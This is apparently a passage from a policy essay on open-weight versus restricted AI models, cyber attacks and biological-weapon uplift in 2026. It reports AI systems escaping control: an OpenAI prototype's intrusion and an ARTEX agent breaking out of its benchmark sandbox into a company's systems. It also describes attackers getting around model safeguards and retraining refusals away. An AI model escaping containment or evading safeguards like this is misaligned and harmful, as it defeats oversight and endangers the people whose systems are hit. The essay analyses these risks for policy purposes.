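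Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in OpenAI's announcement and called for broad access to AI for every defender. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has a commercial interest in broad access.

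In a reply that Anthropic published three days after the letter, Dario Amodei accepts much of the letter's economic case but rejects its claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponize a dangerous virus, while vaccines and other defenses would take years even in the best case. He also disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and proposes mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

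Both sides of this exchange have commercial interests at stake. Axios reported that Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter added to accusations, including from the White House adviser David Sacks, that it was using safety to protect its closed-model business. The letter's supporters include Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, and companies that want to avoid paying frontier prices.

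The July intrusion supports the signatories' view about software but doesn't bear on Amodei's example. Defenders can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that fast. An advantage for defenders in computing would therefore lower existential risk only to the extent that the worst cyberattacks contribute to it.

### Outside scrutiny

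The signatories also compare open models to open-source software, where many people can read the code and find mistakes. They warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

Bostrom gives a reason to think that outside scrutiny helps safety more than capability. A developer that overestimates its model's abilities soon finds out, because the model fails at its tasks, but one that overestimates its model's safety may not find out until something goes badly wrong. Outsiders who don't share the developer's optimism are therefore especially useful on safety. They may also care more about the public interest, though Bostrom notes that this reverses if the insiders are unusually conscientious and the outsiders are not.

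The comparison with software is imperfect. A programmer can find an error by reading source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and researchers can explain only part of what those numbers do. Attackers can also study the weights as easily as anyone else.

The argument is stronger against keeping a model secret altogether. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) points out that outside researchers understand least the systems that a company uses only internally, and that laws that apply when a product reaches the market may not cover them. Withholding a model from the public does not remove the risks of using it inside the company. The model can still write code, run experiments and help train its successor. If its aims are wrong, it may influence that successor before anyone outside knows either exists. A small group inside the company could also use the model to gain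 unusual power without the public noticing.

Outsiders could not have tested OpenAI's prototype, for example, because they had no access to it, and its first known effect on the outside world was a break-in. OpenAI says its own security team also noticed unusual activity. But Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that employees did not begin to see signs of the escape in the company's systems until the weekend of 18 July, two days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

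But publishing the prototype's weights would have been a poor remedy, since anyone could then have run it unsupervised. Outsiders can inspect a model without it being released to the public. After the incident, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, to assess how its models had behaved. With the same access before the test began, they might have found the weaknesses in time. The need for scrutiny is therefore mostly a reason to let independent experts examine internal models early and in depth, and to require companies to disclose what those models can do. Open weights are more useful for research that companies wouldn't approve, such as work that might embarrass them.

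### Learning by use

Public access may also help society adapt to AI gradually. If people use a series of increasingly strong models, schools, courts, companies and regulators can learn what goes wrong with each one and respond before the next is released. Altman defended OpenAI's releases on these grounds in 2023. If a laboratory instead developed AI in secret and its first release was already very powerful, these institutions would have no earlier experience to draw on.

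In Bostrom's version of the argument, outsiders who know what AI can do and what is likely to come next can forecast the risks better and invest more in reducing them. They need information about capabilities and plans to do this, but access to code or weights may add little. A developer could publish test results and demonstrations of a model without releasing it.

The world learned a lot about AI agents from the July intrusion, mostly through the disclosure of an internal failure rather than through public use. OpenAI tightened its controls, and other companies learned that they needed a capable model ready for an emergency. Public use shows other things, such as how people come to depend on AI and which safeguards they find annoying enough to switch off. Developers cannot easily predict from tests how millions of people will behave.

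Practice with early models also has to prepare people for later ones. Experience with models that cannot resist correction may teach people little about models that can, and might even make them overconfident. Gradual release lowers existential risk only if the early failures resemble the later dangers, are small enough to survive, and lead someone to change course. It loses most of its benefit if each model is released before anyone has time to respond to the previous one.

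### Would open models slow the frontier?

Another argument from July 2026 is that free models cut the leading companies' profits, leaving them less money to build stronger models. Forkast's report on the open-weights letter attributes to OpenAI's head of strategic futures the view that open-weight models slow AI capital spending. Forkast treats this view as part of a commercial effort to protect prices. Someone who wants more time to prepare for superintelligence could see the slowdown as a benefit.

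In a hypothetical case, a company spends $12 billion on a new model, which earns $1.5 billion a month above its running costs until an open-weight model matches it and the profit disappears. If that takes 12 months, the model earns $18 billion and the company makes a $6 billion profit. If it takes six months, the model earns $9 billion and the company loses $3 billion. Investors who expected an open-weight match within six months would fund a smaller model or none.

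Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter hold that temporary monopoly profits pay for innovation. On that view, Bostrom wrote in 2017, a general rule that forced developers to be open could reduce research spending. But he also listed reasons why companies innovate without a monopoly. They gain skill and reputation, they profit from a short head start, and they may sell something else that becomes more valuable, as chips do when AI models are free. Openness also spares researchers from duplicating each other's work. Bostrom concluded that openness could speed up or slow down progress overall.

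The investor Tunguz argues, contrary to the view Forkast reports, that competition tends to speed up innovation. Tunguz notes that OpenAI has halved the cost of running its models, and that the developers of Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, have redesigned part of it. Tunguz also reports that in July 2026 the median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the cheapest was roughly 90% cheaper. These figures show pressure on prices, but not whether that pressure leads companies to spend less on frontier AI. Even if spending fell, progress could continue if competition led companies to get more from each dollar of computing.

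Even if open models slow spending, the effect on existential risk is uncertain. Governments that want AI for military reasons will pay for it without expecting a profit. In the invented example, when the company's exclusive period shrinks from 12 months to six, it has less money to build with but also six fewer months in which it could pause to make its model safe without being overtaken.

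## What happened when the strongest hacking models were withheld in 2026?

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models in 2026 is the closest thing so far to a field test of restricted access. On 7 April the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. The program was meant to let them fix important software before other developers built equally strong models and perhaps released them without safeguards.

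### Project Glasswing and the June shutdown

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to the model to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It had also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

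On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company predicted that many rivals would have models this strong within 6 to 12 months. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. By that estimate, the roughly 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of those who needed access.

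Anthropic next released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards, but offered Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, and the restrictions ended around 30 June.

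The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said officials seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a product to defend, and the government published no case to compare with Anthropic's. Still, a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a safeguard strict enough to stop every attacker would also obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face discovered in July.

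The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for, although the order didn't cover Mythos Preview.

### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

Anthropic published its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), on 22 May. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

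Open-source software was harder to secure because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview and hired outside security firms to check its findings. Reviewers examined 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were that severe.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the public totals for May. Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to 2 November.

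| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Repair became the bottleneck because each flaw still needed hours of human attention. Somebody had to reproduce it, judge how serious it was, check whether a fix already existed and write a report, and then a maintainer had to design and release a patch. Maintainers were already sorting through many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November the outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. They confirmed 94.2% of those, but Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report all the confirmed flaws. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without an independent check.

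Critics distrusted Anthropic's figures. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about data that outsiders couldn't examine. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger around the end of August. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can repeat these comparisons.

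Garrity also doubted the share confirmed as real, because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry also counts as withdrawn when somebody edits its details and gives it a new record. However, the page also counts duplicates and flaws that a maintainer doesn't intend to fix as "real". The 94.2% figure is therefore a fair measure of how rarely the model invents a flaw, but it is a poor guide to how many useful repairs its reports lead to. Maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, received five reported vulnerabilities and confirmed one.

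### How far behind were the open models?

The value of the defenders' head start depended on how soon a similarly strong model became available without safeguards. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated this lag for open-weight models. It counted the months between the release of each leading open model and the releases of closed models that performed about as well.

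AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as exploiting a website or reverse-engineering a program, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for people with ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

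The second kind was a simulated network that the model had to attack from start to finish on its own. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

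The estimate is rough. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and AISI gave less weight to the networks because it had few of them. AISI probably underrated the open models slightly, since it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them. Counting from release dates also leaves out the time when only the developer has the model, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview for weeks before telling anyone.

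AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the test's highest level, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

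But Kimi K3 did finish the whole simulated attack once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10% and the tries are independent, an attacker who made 22 tries would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten tries are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A failed attempt on a real network might also alert somebody, whereas the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had also deliberately included a route to the goal.

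Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The US models were tested with their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, so the comparison shows the models' skill rather than what an ordinary customer could get each one to do. The agencies called their results preliminary and based Kimi K3's overall score on ExploitBench alone.

### When is a head start long enough?

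A flaw is closed in time only if the maintainer receives a report, a patch is ready, and users install it before attackers get a model as strong as the defenders'.

Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and the industry's usual rules allow users about 45 days to install a patch before the details come out. A flaw reported at once would then be closed in about two months, within even a four-month head start. But if three months pass before someone checks the flaw, and the maintainer then takes the full 90 days that the rules allow, the total is seven and a half months, which is longer than any lag AISI measured in 2026.

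Repairs were slow. Between 22 May and 2 November the number of patched open-source flaws rose by 532, or about 100 a month. The dashboard total of 421 that Garrity saw at the end of August implies much the same pace before and after that date, so repairs did not speed up even as reports tripled. On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At 100 a month, maintainers would need almost four years to patch them. Patching all 5,087 reported flaws within seven months would have required about 730 patches a month, and within four months about 1,270.

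This overstates the danger in some ways. Many of the reports concern minor flaws or mistakes, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced. Maintainers also seem to have dealt with the worst problems first. In May they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, or 14%, but only about 2% of the rest. The totals also leave out flaws that companies fixed in their own code, including over 2,100 that customers patched in three weeks using a public Claude model.

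In another respect the calculation is too optimistic, because a patch protects nobody until people install it. A published patch can also help attackers by revealing the flaw that remains in unpatched machines. In Anthropic's tests before the launch, Mythos Preview could turn such flaws into working attacks.

At a steady rate of k patches a month, a head start of m months yields k × m repairs, so doubling the rate achieves as much as doubling the head start. In 2026, doubling the rate would have meant paying and helping more people to check and fix code, while doubling the head start would have meant somehow holding back open models for another four to seven months. Glasswing did some of the former when Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups at the launch. Anthropic also gave up to $100 million in credits for using the model, but these mostly helped members find more flaws.

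Nobody knows whether the head start has ended, or exactly when. Adding the lag AISI found to the April announcement gives a date between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Kimi K3 had clearly not done so by July. Mythos Preview also wasn't the only strong model. AISI saw a comparable jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and by July four publicly available closed models had completed "The Last Ones" in tests.

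### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks using AI rose while defenders were still working through the backlog. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed the rise since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency blamed freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a company's models without its permission.

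The most common of these programs was ARTEX. It has no AI model of its own, so an operator connects it to one, sets a goal and leaves a group of AI agents to pursue it. Its developer published it on 26 July for testing systems with their owners' permission, and attackers were using it within weeks (Help Net Security, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, 2026). The developer withdrew the code in October, after people had made more than 12,000 copies.

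In a November alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI said some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. It cited attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal details of about 67,000 people. In a broader warning on 5 December, the FBI described campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

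The best evidence on which models the attackers used comes from ten ARTEX installations that the security company Check Point found because their operators had left their databases open to the internet. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese models dominated, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, and that three of the ten installations had American models configured. Check Point saw safeguards intervene only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then continued the attack with a more permissive Chinese model. Ten careless operators are not a fair sample of the more than 2,500 systems that Check Point linked to ARTEX, but the FBI also described DeepSeek's Flash models as the most used.

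It is less clear that open weights were what mattered. DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet, and Check Point used that service's prices to estimate that one two-week campaign cost $700 to $1,500. An attacker who pays for the service does not need the weights. The FBI attributed these models' popularity to their ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards, all of which a closed model could also offer. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* provides stronger evidence that weights matter, reporting the NCSC's observation that Russian hackers have adapted and retrained open models to suit their intelligence needs.

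Some attackers also used closed services. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that the intruder in the South Korean attacks relied mainly on a DeepSeek model but also ran Anthropic's Claude Code and xAI's Grok. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* summarizes Amazon's account of agents that stole access by searching exposed applications for the keys customers use to reach AI models. The agents tested the keys and pooled them to pay for more searching. A ban on open weights would do nothing about stolen keys, and nobody has published figures on how many attacks used open models, resold or stolen access, or ordinary accounts.

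None of these accounts names Mythos Preview among the attackers' tools. Anthropic seems to have kept the model from the attackers, but they carried out their attacks without it. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved was new. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default and leaked passwords, badly configured systems and poorly protected interfaces between programs. Glasswing was mostly repairing other kinds of weakness, such as subtle flaws in operating systems, and those repairs do little to stop an intruder who has the password.

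So the autumn attacks are poor evidence of whether Glasswing worked. We can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Comparing the months before and after helps little, because ARTEX appeared in July and cheap models were improving throughout.

One failed campaign to steal cryptocurrency does favor withholding the strongest models. ARTEX agents exchanged 400,791 messages in pursuit of 292 objectives but earned the attacker nothing. Some agents mistook a server's "success" reply for proof that they had stolen the money. A more capable model would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

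### From hacking to existential risk

People can recover from nearly all the harm described here. Companies can change passwords, restore files and rebuild systems, although nobody can make stolen personal data secret again. Anthropic estimates that, for most Glasswing partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Even an attack of that size would fall far short of extinction or permanent ruin unless several other things also went wrong.

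Hacking could threaten human survival if attackers shut down power, water and food supplies across many countries for longer than people can survive without them. Repair crews would have to fail nearly everywhere, including in places that can run their equipment by hand. Hacking might instead lead to some other catastrophe, if it let a group steal the weights of a far more dangerous model or made a nuclear power believe it was under attack. Patch counts and tests on simulated office networks provide very little evidence about the security of power grids, model weights or nuclear command.

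An AI system might also hack for its own purposes. In the autumn, a security researcher was running the agent ARTEX in a benchmark test when it escaped its isolated environment and broke into an internal sales application at the software company WorkOS. WorkOS was slow to notice. The researcher, who had been careless, not malicious, deleted the data. Such an agent would add to existential risk only if it could also resist being shut down.

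## Would wider access put biological weapons within more people's reach?

The argument that misuse of AI could threaten human survival depends mostly on biological weapons, because a contagious virus can spread from the few people an attacker infects to many others. A vaccine may take years to develop, so Amodei's claim that attackers could outpace defenders is more plausible in biology than in computing.

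Successful biological attacks have been very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes this to the fact that few people who want to kill on a large scale also have the expertise and resources to do it. Wider access to AI would raise the risk if it gave that expertise to people who already have the intent.

### How researchers measure uplift

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines uplift as the capability an adversary gains from an AI model beyond what other public tools, such as search engines and scientific literature, would allow. A study of uplift therefore needs a comparison group that has the internet but no AI. Showing that a chatbot gave somebody dangerous information is not enough, because a search might have found the same information.

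Some studies test knowledge with exam questions. In others, people write a plan and experts grade it. In the most expensive ones, people carry out harmless versions of the work in a laboratory.

The non-profit SecureBio wrote the best-known exam, the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it. Novices with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%.

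A model can score well on such a test even if most people using it would still fail in the laboratory. Suppose a project has five steps. A novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four, which require knowledge, and a 5% chance of completing the last, which requires manual skill. The chance of finishing is 0.5⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.3%. A model that made the first four steps certain would raise this sixteenfold, to 5%, but more knowledge would not raise it further unless the model also helped with the manual work. The model would get full marks on a knowledge test, although 95% of the novices using it would still fail to finish the project.

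Novices may also get less out of a model than an examiner does. Experts write the exam questions in precise technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when the answer is wrong.

### What novices gained

AI helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, worked under just one of these conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four tests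 that allowed a comparison.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Participants knew which condition they were in, which may have affected their effort, and a few found some of the exam questions online.

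The advantage mostly disappeared in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial that the non-profit Active Site ran with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without a teacher on tasks that together modeled the production of a virus. A group of 77 had the internet and AI models with their safety filters switched off, and the other 76 participants had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

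So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a useful effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI made success less likely) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

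Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely at a computer, and the original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Some failures that had looked like poor laboratory technique were therefore due to bad advice. The 41% may overstate novices' laboratory skill, since people who plan well may also be better at laboratory work. The finding still matters because, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice.

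Both experiments used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) reports that many biology test questions now provide little information about new models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought most relevant to real risk. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models could well produce a different result.

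Forecasters have expected only a small change. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to finish. Afterwards, the median forecast for a repeat in 2026 was 7%. Respondents made this second forecast before Rodriguez and colleagues published the reanalysis.

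### What trained people gain

Laboratory trials of uplift have so far concentrated on novices, who may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training could gain more, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes a harmless experiment with the start-up Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 proposed changes that made a routine laboratory method 79 times more efficient, though this was only one method in one setting.

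Most other evidence comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials found that Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notably helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this finding contributed to stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Early trials of this kind could have as few as eight to ten participants.

In April 2026 Anthropic ran a virology planning trial of Mythos Preview, the model it was withholding because of its hacking skills. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the model's system card, records that participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the earlier Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol. The comparison measures progress between the two models, not how much either helps compared with using the internet alone.

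In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic wrote that the slightly older Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

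The November card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a test with expert teams. Thirteen of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model's assessments of what was new or important were often wrong. The model seems to speed up reading and computation a good deal but add little expert judgment.

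Anthropic reached all these verdicts itself. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that some of the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic didn't ask outsiders to check its conclusion about the higher threshold.

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical research organizations can apply for access to Mythos, while the public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards. Vetted access therefore goes to the people most able to put the model's advice into practice, whether to help or to harm.

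### Models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models cannot divide users in this way, and these models already offer expert-level book knowledge. In November 2026 the US company Reflection AI released an open-weight model called Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models on SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, and a score of 31% is above the expert median.

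The models' built-in safeguards vary. Beam refused 65% of a set of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the 13 models refused 36% or less. Users can train these refusals away, so Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after retraining.

OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its own open-weight model. Its researchers retrained the model for biological and cyber misuse and compared the result with other open and closed models. The retrained version fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling and that both groups of novices had used. Such a test can underestimate the danger if the testers retrain the model poorly or if later attackers have better methods.

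A more durable safeguard is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The 2025 study *Deep Ignorance* tested this approach. Tse and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist harmful retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, without losing unrelated abilities. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Researchers also don't yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities. Reflection AI filtered sexual content and personal data out of Beam's training material, but left filters for specific dangers to future models.

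Anthropic also considers modular training promising, citing its own research with the company AE Studio. Such methods generally aim to confine risky knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can leave out of a public release. If the methods withstand retraining, a developer could give biologists the full model and everyone else a version without that part.

Developers can also delay publishing the weights. The developer of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, first had vetted security partners test it, then offered wider access through its own servers, and released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. Delay helps only if the test results could lead the developer to change or cancel the release.

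Reflection AI also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The averages were 0.4 and 6.6 points, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot establish that, because it had no comparison group using only the internet. The one high score also deserves more attention than the medians of zero, because an attack needs only one person to succeed.

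### The dispute over added risk

Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that text was never the main obstacle to biological weapons. An attacker also needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and must get past purchasing controls and companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. Closed models can provide much of the same text, and foreign open models will remain available whatever US law requires. Frank would strengthen biosecurity directly rather than restrict open models.

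The Active Site trial supports part of this. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and every material they needed, yet about 94% failed. Real attackers would also have to obtain the laboratory and materials without attracting notice.

SecureBio's scientists think people overrate the skill barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic laboratory skills, which take weeks or months to learn, from the expert judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm require only the basic skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so many people already have those skills. The trial's eight weeks might also have been too short for beginners who would have succeeded in a year.

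DNA screening is a stronger obstacle because it doesn't depend on a model's knowledge or refusals. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends making it mandatory and suggests that such physical checkpoints may hold up better than data filters or refusals. But AI could weaken screening too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median expert at evading screening in computer tests, though this doesn't prove that a real supplier would fill the order.

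The other half of Frank's case is that releasing one more model adds little risk if similar models are already public. Reflection AI used this reasoning to release Beam, comparing it with other open models and finding no material increase in risk. The reasoning is sound for a single developer, since withholding Beam would not have removed the other 12 models.

Judging each open model only by the risk it adds to existing open models works badly as a rule for every developer. Suppose each new open model makes a successful attack 5% more likely than the best open model before it did. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after 15 releases the chance of a successful attack would have doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1). Tse and colleagues warn of this effect and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A fixed baseline would reveal the growth. For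 example, regulators could compare what an attacker could do with each new model to what the attacker could do with only the internet, or with the open models of a particular year, and apply the same limit to every developer.

### What the studies imply for p

In the many-actors estimate, p is the yearly chance that one person with access causes a catastrophe, which is roughly the chance that the person tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Uplift studies measure only part of the chance of success. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made participants in the Active Site trial about 1.3 times as likely to complete all three core tasks, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.4. If p rose from one in a million to 1.3 in a million and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe among a million actors would rise from 63% to 73%. The one-in-a-million figure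 is invented, and the trial used models that are now well over a year old.

A single p for everybody also hides the difference between novices and trained people. The next table uses invented numbers for both.

| Group | Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0009 |
| Trained biologists | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.0010 |

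Here AI makes novices ten times as likely to succeed and biologists only twice as likely, yet its help to biologists adds slightly more risk. A trial that found no uplift for novices would not detect the added risk from biologists.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how laboratory uplift would affect the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the Active Site results. If a future trial found that AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%, the median would be 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the forecast risk from the original 0.3%, as would happen if a third of that risk grew fivefold and the rest stayed the same. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than laboratory success, because the question also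 covered accidents, and attackers would still face obstacles outside the laboratory.

### From a pandemic to extinction

An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would kill about one person in 80,000, and humanity recovered even from the far deadlier 1918 influenza. The yearly risk of extinction is the forecasters' 0.3% multiplied by the chance that such an outbreak kills everyone or leaves too few survivors to recover. Trials of laboratory skill do not help to estimate that chance. If it is one in a thousand, the yearly risk is three in a million, and if it is one in a million, the risk is three in a billion.

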